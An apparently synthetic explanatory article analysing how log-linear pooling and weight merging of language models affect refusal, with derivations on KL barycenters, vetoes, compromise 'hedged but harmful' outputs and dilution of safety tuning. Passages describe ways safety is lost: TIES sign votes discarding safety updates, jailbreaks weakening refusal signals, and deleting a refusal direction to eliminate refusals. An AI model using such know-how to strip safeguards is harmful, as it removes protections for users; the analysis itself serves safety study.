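# Log-linear pooling, weight merging and the survival of safety behaviours in fused generative models

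## Background: fused models, pooled outputs and refusal

A fused generative model combines two or more trained models, called its components, into one system with a single output. The practice developed around open-weight language models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters (the weights) so that anyone can download them, train them further and combine the results. Someone with one model tuned on mathematics and another tuned on medical text, for example, may want a single model with both skills. Many open-weight models have also had safety training, and its most visible effect is refusal, in which the model declines a request such as how to build a bomb. Whether the fused model still refuses depends on how many of its components did and on how they were combined.

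The two broad methods of fusing models are pooling and merging. Pooling runs every component and combines the probabilities they give to possible outputs. Merging computes the weights of one new network from the weights of the components and runs only that network. The theory of pooling is better developed. One form, the log-linear pool, multiplies the components' probabilities together and allows exact predictions about refusal. Merging is more widely used, so it matters how far predictions about pools carry over to merged models.

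### What a language model outputs

Given a piece of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. These probabilities form its output distribution. The network first computes a score for each token, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which makes all the values positive and their sum 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with four candidate words after "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding 5 to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter.

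To write a sentence, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It can draw the token at random according to the network's probabilities (sampling) or always take the most likely one (greedy decoding). Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole response, so the network also defines a distribution over complete responses.

### Fine-tuning, safety tuning and refusal

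In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Jurafsky and Martin describe two rounds of fine-tuning for a chat model. Instruction tuning uses instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked accepted and the other rejected, and makes responses like the accepted one more likely. One of their prompts asks how to embezzle money. The accepted response is a refusal that describes embezzling as a felony, while the rejected one starts by suggesting fake expense reports. Safety tuning is either kind of fine-tuning applied to harmful requests.

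Safety training needs little data. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, cite work by Bianchi and colleagues in which adding 500 safety examples to a large instruction dataset made models substantially less harmful. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four pretrained-only models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones. When the safety examples were in the usual format, one of the four, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, complied with only 2% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

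Kim and Kim also split refusals into two parts, typically a stock statement that the model cannot help, followed by a reason. After training on both parts, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to blow up either a house or a balloon. After training on the reasons alone, it warned against blowing up the house and gave steps for the balloon. Refusing the balloon request is a false refusal, the rejection of a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. The warning about the house contains no statement of refusal, but it counts as a refusal because it withholds the requested help. The probability of refusal is therefore the total probability of all responses that withhold the requested help, whatever their wording.

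A model can also decline because it does not know the answer, which is a different behaviour with its own training data. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained both kinds of refusal into the same models, one after the other. Training safety refusal first gave high safety refusal rates but substantially damaged general ability. The reverse order produced both kinds of refusal without that damage.

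### Pooling and merging

Most of the machine-learning literature calls pooling "ensembling". Khan, Nief and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Model Merging*, separate it from what they call weight aggregation: the first combines only the models' output logits, the second their parameters. For language models the usual procedure, and the one in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), is to combine next-token distributions at each step of generation. Every component computes its distribution, a rule turns these into one, the software picks a token, and all the components continue from the same extended text. (Routing, which sends each query to a single model, is something else.)

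The drawback of pooling is that every component has to run, so a pool of four equally large components needs about four times the memory and computation of one. A merged model takes no more resources to run than any one of its components, as Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, and its operator has only one model to store and serve. This is the main reason why people with open weights mostly merge models instead of pooling them. It also helps that merging needs no additional training and that toolkits such as MergeKit make it easy. Model developers use merging too. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on the LFM2 family of language models, describes the developers' own implementations of several merging methods.

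Despite this saving, merging can lower quality. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) compared ways of combining models that have small sets of task-specific parameters, trained with little compute, and found that the merging methods did worse than ensembling. The comparison measured ordinary task performance, and refusal may not follow the same pattern.

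Merging also places stricter demands on the components. They must have the same architecture, so that each weight has a counterpart in the other networks. They should also be fine-tuned from a common base model. Song and Zheng explain that a network's hidden units can be reordered without changing what it computes, so two networks trained from scratch may have equivalent parts in different positions, and averaging them mixes unrelated parts. Fine-tuned copies of one network keep the original arrangement.

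Several merging methods work with the task vector, which is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights of the model before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry in the task vector is 0.03. Five methods recur in the literature (the small numerical examples below are invented):

- Linear averaging takes the weighted average of each weight across the components, with shares that sum to 1. Applied to several fine-tuned versions of one model, it produces a "model soup".
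- SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) moves from one model's weights to the other's along an arc instead of a straight line, which keeps the merged weights from shrinking in overall size. Halfway between two vectors of length 1 at right angles, linear averaging gives a vector of length 0.71 and SLERP one of length 1. It handles only two models at a time. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) credits the technique to Shoemake, who published it in 1985.
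- Task arithmetic multiplies each task vector by a chosen coefficient and adds the results to the common base. A negative coefficient subtracts a behaviour. When the coefficients sum to 1, the outcome is identical to linear averaging.
- TIES (trim, elect sign and merge) sets the smallest entries of each task vector to zero, finds the dominant sign at each position, and averages only the entries that have that sign. Entries of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.3 come out as 0.5.
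- DARE (drop and rescale) sets a random share of each task vector's entries to zero and scales up the rest to compensate, so that after a 90% drop the survivors grow tenfold. Another method, such as task arithmetic or TIES, then does the merging.

If only one component has had safety tuning, and the others' combined update to a weight is larger and has the opposite sign, the TIES sign vote discards the safety update to that weight.

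### KL divergence, log-odds and attack success rate

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The divergence of P from Q is the sum of P(y) × ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over all outputs y, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. If P gives refusal a probability of 0.9 and Q gives it 0.5, with compliance as the only alternative, the divergence of P from Q is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.51, so the order has to be stated.

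The refusal log-odds for a prompt is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of refusing. A refusal probability of 0.9 gives ln 9, about 2.2; a probability of 0.5 gives 0, and 0.1 gives about −2.2. The scale stretches differences near 0 and 1, so going from 0.99 to 0.999 (4.6 to 6.9) is a slightly larger step than going from 0.5 to 0.9 (0 to 2.2).

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful, compliant answer. If a model gives 12 such answers to 200 requests, its rate is 6%. A response can also neither refuse nor comply harmfully, so the attack success rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) sorts responses into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, and counts harmless generalities given in reply to a harmful request as safe compliance. Its "harmful compliance rate"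 is close to an attack success rate. The study used two different language models as judges. Their measurements of needless refusal were highly stable, but their verdicts on harmful compliance varied substantially. Attack success rates from studies with different judges are therefore hard to compare.

The decoding method also affects measured refusal rates. Kim and Kim used greedy decoding, as did Al Hasan and Biswas, so each prompt yields one fixed response. If the opening words of a refusal are only slightly more likely than the alternatives, the model refuses that prompt every time, but a small shift in the probabilities can make it never refuse. A refusal rate measured this way therefore gives little indication of how close the model was to complying.

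### Inherited safety and unshared safety

There are two cases to consider when asking whether safety behaviour survives fusion. In the first, the common base already refused harmful requests and every component inherited this behaviour, as when someone merges a mathematics version and a medical version of the same chat model. The original safety training is in the base weights. The task vectors contain none of it, though they may well include changes that damage it.

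In the second case, only some components have the behaviour, because only they were safety-tuned. The behaviour then lies in their task vectors, and averaging dilutes it. For example, an equal linear average of a safety-tuned model and a mathematics model, both from the same untuned base, is the base plus half of each task vector, but halving the change in weights will not necessarily halve the number of refusals.

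The word "base" can be confusing here because many people use "base model" for a model fresh from pretraining, which has little refusal to pass on. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed the open model OLMo-3 through its training. Each version of the network has a direction in its internal activity that separates requests it refuses from requests it accepts. The cosine between the pretrained model's direction and the finished chat model's was only 0.155, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions score near 0. The directions that encode moral content had settled by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, without rebuilding them. This evidence comes from a single model, but it suggests that components with only a pretrained base in common share much of their moral comprehension and very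 little of their refusal. If each component then had its own safety tuning, all of them would refuse, but through weight changes that nobody had made to match.

### What "safety" covers

People expect a safe model to refuse harmful requests, but also to recognise harm, answer harmless requests that merely look dangerous, and resist attacks such as jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a request to get past the refusal. A model can have some of these abilities without the others, and a merge might preserve one and lose another.

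Recognising that a request is harmful and refusing it are the most clearly separable. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models represent the two along different internal directions. Some jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal signal without removing the model's internal judgement that the request is harmful, and fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changes that judgement. When Reblitz-Richardson deleted the refusal direction from OLMo-3, the model's refusal rate fell from 0.25 to zero, while its performance on moral judgement hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75).

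How often a model refuses plain harmful requests is also a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. The Llama-3.1-8B model that complied with 2% of AdvBench requests averaged 0.21 on four jailbreak-style benchmarks, where lower scores are safer.

As for harmless requests, Al Hasan and Biswas compared needless refusal with harmful compliance across 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.032). Four of their models, tested on a benchmark of borderline prompts called OR-Bench, show how wide the spread is:

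| Model | Harmful prompts answered harmfully | Harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Qwen-2.5-7B did well at both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, so the two goals are compatible. Airavata-7B, a model from India, refused two in five harmless prompts but gave harmful answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. A merge that raises the overall refusal rate therefore does not necessarily make the model safer.

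## What a log-linear pool does to a single choice

Suppose two models receive the same harmful request. One refuses with probability 98% and the other with probability 5%, and refusing and complying are the only possible outputs. With equal pooling weights, an arithmetic mixture averages the two probabilities and refuses 51.5% of the time. A log-linear pool with the same weights takes the geometric mean for each output, which is √(0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.221 for refusal and √(0.02 × 0.95) ≈ 0.138 for compliance. Dividing the refusal value by the sum of the two, 0.359, gives a refusal probability of 62%.

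The general rule has the same two steps. For components p₁ to pₙ with pooling weights w₁ to wₙ, the weighted geometric mean at an output y is

G(y) = p₁(y)^w₁ × p₂(y)^w₂ × … × pₙ(y)^wₙ

The pool then gives y the probability G(y)/Z, where Z is the sum of G over all outputs. Z, the affinity of the components, equals 1 when they are identical and is close to 0 when outputs that are likely under one component are very unlikely under another. In *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions*, de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2015) use Hölder's inequality to prove that Z never exceeds 1.

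The results below apply when the pool makes a single choice of output, which can be one token or a complete response. They do not automatically carry over to text written one pooled token at a time, which involves many choices.

### Two ways of being close to every component

Multiplying probabilities may look arbitrary, but the log-linear pool is the solution to a natural problem: find the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences to the components. Let p be any candidate. Its weighted sum is

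w₁ KL(p ‖ p₁) + … + wₙ KL(p ‖ pₙ) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/G(y))

This holds because the weights sum to 1, so that ln p(y) appears exactly once, while the weighted logarithms of the components' probabilities add up to ln G(y). Now G(y) is Z times the pool's probability for y, and substituting this turns the right-hand side into

KL(p ‖ pool) − ln Z

Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p is the pool and positive otherwise. The pool is therefore the unique minimiser, and the minimum is −ln Z. In the example with refusal rates of 98% and 5%, the minimum is −ln 0.359, or 1.024, and the arithmetic mixture gives a slightly higher value, 1.045.

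Putting the components first in each divergence changes the answer. If m is the arithmetic mixture, splitting ln(pᵢ/p) into ln(pᵢ/m) + ln(m/p) and averaging over the components gives

w₁ KL(p₁ ‖ p) + … + wₙ KL(pₙ ‖ p) = KL(m ‖ p) + a constant

The constant is the components' own weighted divergence from m, which does not involve p, so the unique minimiser is m.

Both results are well established. *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* (Abbas, 2009) derives the two pools from the two directions of KL divergence, and *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (Vecer, 2026) proves both identities in a single proposition. The pool is called a "KL barycenter" by analogy with a centre of mass. *ScoreFusion* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses the same closed form to fuse diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise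 step by step.

The two directions of the divergence penalise different mistakes. With the candidate p first, the divergence is large if p gives substantial probability to an output that some component almost never produces, so the log-linear pool concentrates on outputs to which every component gives non-negligible probability. With the components first, the divergence is large if p leaves out something a component does produce, so the arithmetic mixture keeps every component's outputs, including the harmful answers of the least safe one.

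*Information from coincidences* (Balsubramani, 2026) generalises the identity to any real exponents, whether or not they sum to 1. This adds a term equal to the entropy of p times (the sum of the exponents minus 1), which is zero for ordinary pooling weights. Whole-number exponents can be interpreted as keeping only outputs that match. For example, if one output is drawn from each of two models and kept only when the two match, the kept outputs follow the renormalised product of the two distributions, with both exponents equal to 1. In the running example, the draws match 6.8% of the time, and 72% of the matches are refusals. A log-linear pool with weights of one half is a milder version of this test and gives 62% refusals.

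### Opinion pooling and external Bayesianity

Statisticians developed both pools to combine experts' forecasts. *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience* (Allard, Comunian and Renard, 2012) credits the linear pool, its term for the arithmetic mixture, to a 1961 paper by Stone and mentions an older attribution to Laplace. The main argument for the log-linear pool is how it handles new evidence. Experts who all accept the same likelihood for some data can pool their forecasts and then apply Bayes' rule to the result, or they can each apply Bayes' rule first and then pool. A pooling rule that gives the same answer in either order is called externally Bayesian, a term that *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) attributes to Madansky. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) shows that, under certain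 regularity conditions, the log-linear pool is the only such rule.

For a language model, a Bayesian update multiplies the probability of each output by some factor and renormalises. A filter that deletes certain outputs does this with factors of 0 and 1, and fine-tuning can also be written as such a factor, called a tilt. If some change halves the weight of refusal in both models of the running example, their refusal rates fall to 96.1% and 2.6%.

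| Rule | Change each model, then pool | Pool, then change the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-linear pool | 45% | 45% |
| Arithmetic mixture | 49% | 35% |

The log-linear pool is consistent because it raises the common factor in each component to that component's weight. The weights sum to 1, so the product contains the factor to the power of 1.

Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, prove that the arithmetic mixture is the only rule under which the pooled probability of any event depends solely on the probabilities that the components give to that event. The mixture's refusal rate can therefore be calculated from the components' refusal rates. They also show that the only rule combining this property with external Bayesianity is a "dictatorship", which simply copies one component. A log-linear pool's refusal rate cannot be determined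 from the components' refusal rates alone.

### The odds of refusal

What else the pool's refusal rate depends on follows from a short calculation. (It is a derivation from the definition of the pool, not a published finding about language models, and the refusal rates in the examples are invented.) Divide the possible outputs into refusals and everything else, and call everything else compliance for short. Let rᵢ be the refusal probability of component i. The probability of a particular refusal is then rᵢ multiplied by the probability of that wording given that the model refuses. The sum of G over all refusals splits in the same way:

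r₁^w₁ × … × rₙ^wₙ × A_R

Here A_R is the affinity of the components' distributions given refusal. It measures how far the models refuse in the same way, regardless of how often they refuse. For compliance the sum is

(1 − r₁)^w₁ × … × (1 − rₙ)^wₙ × A_C

where A_C is the affinity of their distributions given compliance. Dividing one sum by the other cancels Z and leaves an exact formula:

pooled odds of refusal = odds₁^w₁ × … × oddsₙ^wₙ × A_R/A_C

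In logarithms, the pool's refusal log-odds is the weighted average of the components' refusal log-odds plus ln(A_R/A_C).

The step that separates the two groups uses a known property of the pool, which *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes as stability when hypotheses are eliminated. Restricting every component to a subset of outcomes, renormalising, and then pooling gives the same ratios within that subset as the original pool.

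In the running example, the odds of refusal are 49 and 1/19, and the square root of their product is 1.61. If the two affinities are equal, the pool refuses 62% of the time, as before. If A_R is four times A_C, the pool's odds rise to 6.42 and its refusal rate to 87%. If A_R is a quarter of A_C, the odds fall to 0.40 and the refusal rate to 29%. The arithmetic mixture refuses 51.5% of the time in all three cases.

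Descriptions of the log-linear pool often leave out the affinity term. For example, *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes the pool as averaging the experts' log-odds, and illustrates this with two forecasts, (0.001, 0.999) and (0.5, 0.5), which pool to about (0.03, 0.97). Each of the two outcomes in that example can happen in only one way, so both affinities are 1. Allard and colleagues stress that pooling odds and pooling probabilities are equivalent only in this two-outcome case. A language model can refuse or comply in many ways, so the affinity term can matter a lot.

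Whether the pool refuses more or less often than the average log-odds would suggest depends on where the models' wording overlaps. Refusals typically contain a stock statement, as Kim and Kim observed, whereas there are many ways to comply with a request. If two models share their stock phrases but would give different harmful answers, A_R exceeds A_C and the pool refuses more often. Suppose that two models each refuse with probability 0.6, in the same words. Each complies in its own way with probability almost 0.4, and in the other's way with probability 0.000001. The pool refuses 99.8% of the time, whereas the average log-odds would suggest 60%.

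The opposite can happen when models refuse in different styles. For example, suppose refusals take only two forms, a stock apology and a warning with reasons. When the 98% model refuses, it apologises nine times out of ten, and when the 5% model refuses, it gives the warning nine times out of ten. A_R is then 0.6. If both models comply in the same way, A_C is 1 and the pool's refusal rate drops from 62% to 49%, although neither model's own refusal rate has changed.

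The pooling weights matter as well. For the two-outcome version of the running example, the refusal rates are:

| Weight on the model that refuses 98% of the time | Log-linear pool | Arithmetic mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 23% | 28% |
| 0.50 | 62% | 52% |
| 0.75 | 90% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 96% | 89% |

With two possible outputs, the probability that a log-linear pool gives to one of them follows an S-shaped curve as weight shifts from one model to another, because equal steps in weight produce equal steps in log-odds. The probability changes fastest near one half. With more than two outputs, the affinities also change with the weights, and the curve can have another shape. Automatic methods of setting weights can remove a model from the pool. When de Carvalho and colleagues pooled four experts' opinions on a survival probability, choosing the weights to maximise the entropy of the result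 gave all the weight to one expert. Minimising the total KL divergence between the experts and the pool gave that expert 0.96 and another 0.04. Neither criterion measures safety, so either could remove a safety-tuned model.

### The veto

If one component with a positive weight gives an output a probability of exactly zero, the pool does too, because a product with a zero in it is zero. Allard and colleagues call this the 0/1 forcing property. One safe model could therefore in principle block a harmful answer, however likely the other models made it. An arithmetic mixture does not have this property. If one of two equally weighted models gives the answer a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it zero, the mixture gives it 0.25.

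With absolute vetoes, the components can together block every option. If one model rules out refusal and the other rules out compliance, G is zero everywhere and cannot be normalised. Allard and colleagues call this a deadlock and suggest keeping every probability within limits such as 0.001 and 0.999. Vecer describes an extreme case in which the models have no outcomes in common. The weighted KL divergence is then infinite for every candidate, but the arithmetic mixture remains well defined.

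Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so pools of language models avoid deadlock, but no model in the pool has a true veto. Suppose a safe model gives a harmful answer a probability of one in a million and another model gives it 0.5. The geometric mean, before dividing by Z, is about 0.0007. This is about 700 times lower than the less safe model's probability and 700 times higher than the safe model's.

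Adding more components weakens the effect further. If nine of ten equally weighted models give the harmful answer a probability of 0.5 and the tenth gives it one in a million, the geometric mean is 0.13, because raising one in a million to the power of a tenth gives 0.25. A single safety-tuned component can therefore have great influence in a pool of two but rather little in a pool of ten. If the software discards unlikely tokens before pooling, their probabilities become exactly zero, which makes the veto absolute again and brings back the risk of deadlock.

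Engineers who fuse sensor readings face the same trade-off. Koliander and colleagues report that, in tracking several moving objects, log-linear pooling is more sensitive to missed detections, because one sensor that fails to register an object pulls the combined probability down. Linear pooling is more sensitive to clutter, because a false alarm from one sensor survives the averaging. A safety-minded operator wants the pool to be sensitive to the lowest probability for a harmful answer but not for a refusal, because a single model that almost never refuses lowers the pool's probability of refusing in the same way.

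### Answers that neither model favours

The pool can also give its highest probability to something that every component considers unlikely. Suppose that a response can refuse, comply openly, or hedge, wrapping harmful instructions in disclaimers. Two models and their equal-weight pools look like this:

| | Refuse | Comply openly | Hedged but harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
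| Model B | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.0199 |
| Arithmetic mixture | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 |
| Log-linear pool | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.501 |

The geometric mean is 0.0099 for both refusal and open compliance, because each is almost impossible under one of the models. For the hedged answer it is 0.0199, twice as much. Normalisation multiplies all three values by 25. The hedged answer, which each model gives about once in fifty times, becomes the most likely output.

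The pool's definition allows this. The KL barycenter avoids outputs to which any component assigns a very low probability, and the hedged answer is the only one to which neither model does. Allard and colleagues list the log-linear pool as a non-convex method, meaning that a pooled probability can fall outside the range of the components' probabilities, and they do not regard this as a defect. In geoscience the components often represent separate pieces of evidence, and two independent clues that weakly support the same conclusion can together support it more strongly than either does alone. That reasoning is much harder to defend here, because two models' small probabilities for hedged harm are not independent evidence that hedged harm is the right response.

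Bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions show the same effect on a continuous scale. Two Gaussians of equal width, pooled with equal weights, produce a single Gaussian of that width centred halfway between them, as follows from the formulas of Koliander and colleagues. If the originals are far apart, the pool peaks where both were close to zero, while the arithmetic mixture keeps both original peaks.

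*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) measures a component's benefit from pooling as the increase in the average log-probability it gives to outputs when they are drawn from the pool rather than from the component itself. With two outcomes, a log-linear pool can never benefit one of two components without making the other worse off. With three or more outcomes, all the components can benefit. For example, the average rises from −0.67 to −0.53 for each of the two models that shared a refusal but had different ways of complying. Models A and B both lose heavily, because the pool often produces what one of them almost rules out. Under an arithmetic mixture, the components can never all benefit. The paper's explanation is that such a mixture is a random dictatorship, in which one component, selected with a probability equal to its weight, determines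 the output.

These compromise outputs are a particular safety concern because evaluating the component models might not reveal them. Model A, with a harmful response rate of 2%, would pass most tests. Model B would fail, but mainly because it complies openly, which a simple filter might catch. The pool responds harmfully 75% of the time, and two-thirds of those responses take the hedged form that was rare in both models.

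### A bound on the pooled risk

The same algebra limits how harmful a pool can be. Take any set of harmful outputs, and let hᵢ be the total probability that component i gives to it. Summing G over the set gives h₁^w₁ × … × hₙ^wₙ multiplied by the affinity of the components within the set. No affinity exceeds 1, so dropping that factor and dividing by Z leaves

pooled risk ≤ h₁^w₁ × … × hₙ^wₙ / Z

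The pooled risk is at most the product of the components' risks, each raised to its model's weight, divided by the models' total affinity, Z. When the models behave alike, Z is close to 1 and the bound stays close to the components' risks. For example, two models that each carry a 1% risk and have an affinity of 0.9 pool to a risk of at most 1.1%. When the models disagree sharply, Z is small, and dividing by it can raise the bound far above the components' risks. For the hedged answer in the example above, both risks are 0.0199 and Z is 0.0397, so the bound is 50%. The pooled risk equals this bound because the set contains only one answer, which makes the affinity within it 1.

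Affinity cannot be high if one model nearly always refuses a request and the other nearly always complies. With refusal rates of 98% and 5%, Z is at most 0.359, however similar the models' wording. If all compliance is harmful, the weighted product of the risks is 0.138, so the bound is at least 38%. The true risk may be smaller. If A_R is four times A_C, for example, the pool complies only 13% of the time, but showing this requires knowing the affinities as well as each model's risk. The bound is therefore weakest in the case that motivates it, when someone combines a safe model with an unsafe one and hopes the pool will behave like the safe one.

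*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) gives a similar result for copyright. It combines two models trained on separate parts of a dataset, so a work that appears in only one part is unknown to the other model. One version of its algorithm has a normalising constant equal to 1 minus the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This constant is the affinity of two models with equal weights. Another version takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output, a rule related to consensus sampling. In one example, the combined model has an exponentially small probability of reproducing copyrighted material, yet it differs from either original by only about 0.01 in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. These conditions are ideal for pooling because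 the two models agree on almost everything except the text that one of them has memorised. A safety-tuned model and an untuned one may be similarly close on ordinary prompts, but their most probable responses to a harmful request differ.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the copyright definition and still enable verbatim copying. The definition protects against a single prompt that is independent of the training data, but not against many prompts used together. The bound on pooled risk is similarly limited to one draw for one prompt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

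## What changes when the models share a base

Most models that people fuse are fine-tuned copies of one base, which makes their log-linear pool much easier to predict. Each component is the base multiplied by a tilt, and the pool is the base multiplied by a weighted geometric average of the tilts. Behaviour already in the base enters the pool at full strength, while anything that only one component learned counts in proportion to that component's weight.

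### How tuning produces a tilt

Developers often finish training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. To keep the model from drifting into text that scores well but reads badly, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, called the reference. For a given prompt, the goal is the distribution p that maximises

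(average of r(y) under p) − β KL(p ‖ b)

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, b is the reference's distribution and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by β and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

−Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / (b(y) e^(r(y)/β)) )

Let C be the sum of b(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all outputs, and let q(y) be b(y) e^(r(y)/β)/C. The expression then equals ln C − KL(p ‖ q), which is largest when p is q. The ideal tuned model is therefore

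b(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / C

and its tilt is e^(r(y)/β). Suppose the base refuses a request with log-odds of −2 (12%), and the reward is 0.5 higher for refusing than for complying. With β at 0.1, tuning adds 0.5/0.1 = 5 to the log-odds and brings them to +3 (95%). With β at 0.5 it adds only 1, for a refusal rate of 27%.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces this result to information theory from 1966 and 1975. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) describes how language model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this kind of tuning as an approximate Bayesian update of the reference.

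Now pool several such models. The pooling weights sum to 1, so the product contains the base exactly once, and the pool is proportional to

b(y) × e^(w₁r₁(y)/β₁ + … + wₙrₙ(y)/βₙ)

If every component was trained with the same penalty β, the pooled model is the one a developer would ideally get by training once on the weighted average of the rewards. If the penalties differed, a component with a weaker penalty has more influence than its pooling weight suggests, because its reward is divided by a smaller β.

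### When the assumptions fail

Defining a tilt requires almost no assumptions. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that any fine-tuned model, however it was trained, equals its base multiplied by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. That ratio is the tilt, so pooling averages the log-tilts whenever the components share a base. But calculating the tilt from a reward and a β requires a KL penalty, training that reaches the optimum, and the same reference for every component.

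Many developers leave out the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several studies that improved performance without one. As β approaches zero, the tilt grows without limit and the ideal model produces only the highest-reward responses.

Other training methods use a different form of penalty. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) analysed a reinforcement-learning method used for DeepSeek's R1-Zero model. They found that its penalty acts like a KL divergence with the reference first, and that the resulting tilt is not exponential. In the simplest case, with two possible answers, a reward that always favours refusal and β at 0.04, their formula raises a base refusal rate of 12% to 96.5% and one of 0.1% to 96.0%. The log-odds rise by about 5 from the first base rate and 10 from the second, whereas an exponential tilt would raise both by the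 same amount.

A real network also only approximates the optimum, and only on prompts like those in its training. For example, the reward used to train a mathematics model does not determine the model's tilt on a request for bomb-making instructions.

Two teams may start from the same pretrained model but use different references for reinforcement learning, because each uses the model from its own supervised fine-tuning. Pooling their final models gives a geometric mean of the two references, multiplied by the averaged reward tilts. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) finds a similar form, a combined reference times an exponential tilt, for one model trained against several references.

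Standard supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, has no KL penalty, so its optimum is the distribution of the examples, whatever the base was. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, note that such training can end up arbitrarily far from the base. Adding a penalty may still not produce an exponential tilt. *PG-SFT* (2026) examines a KL penalty with the base as the first argument, which makes the target an arithmetic mixture of the base's next-token distribution and the token in the example. If the two have equal weight, the example token's probability rises from 0.12 to 0.56, or from 0.001 to about 0.50.

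Only the third assumption can still hold after supervised fine-tuning, since the components may all start from the same base. If they do, their log-tilts average as before, but we can only know the tilts by measuring them.

### Three predictions

A component's refusal log-odds are the base's log-odds plus a shift due to tuning. Suppose tuning multiplies the probability of every refusal by one factor and the probability of every other response by another. The models then share the same relative probabilities among refusals and among other responses, so the affinity term from the single-choice formula is zero. The pool's refusal log-odds are then the base's plus the weighted average of the shifts. The calculations below use this simple case, with five equally weighted components and invented numbers.

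If the base model already refuses and none of the specialists changes that, the pooled model refuses just as often. For example, if the base has refusal log-odds of +3 (a 95% probability) and five specialists leave them unchanged, the pool also has log-odds of +3, whatever the weights.

Fine-tuning a specialist may change behaviour it inherited from the shared base. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small chat model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and measured how much its performance fell on unrelated benchmarks. It fell little with reinforcement learning, even without an explicit KL penalty, but much more when the model learned the same skill through supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence from the base on the new task predicted the drop, with an R² of 0.71 for the language models and 0.96 for a toy image classifier.

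Those benchmarks did not measure refusal, but *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar pattern for safety. Safety and helpfulness rewards both fell as fine-tuning moved models away from their starting point, though they fell less in larger models. Pooling cannot repair damage that every component shares, so if all five specialists slip from +3 to +2, the pool is also at +2 (88%).

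The second prediction is that pooling dilutes safety found in only one component. If the base and four specialists have refusal log-odds of −2 (12%) and a safety expert has +3 (95%), the average is −1, so the pool refuses 27% of the time. Safety tuning added 5 to the expert's log-odds, which raises the pool's by only 1. An arithmetic mixture does about as badly, refusing 29% of the time. To bring this pool up to 95% on its own, the expert would need log-odds of +23, which means complying about once in ten billion attempts. Pooling also dilutes the other specialists' skills, since each of their tilts counts for only a fifth.

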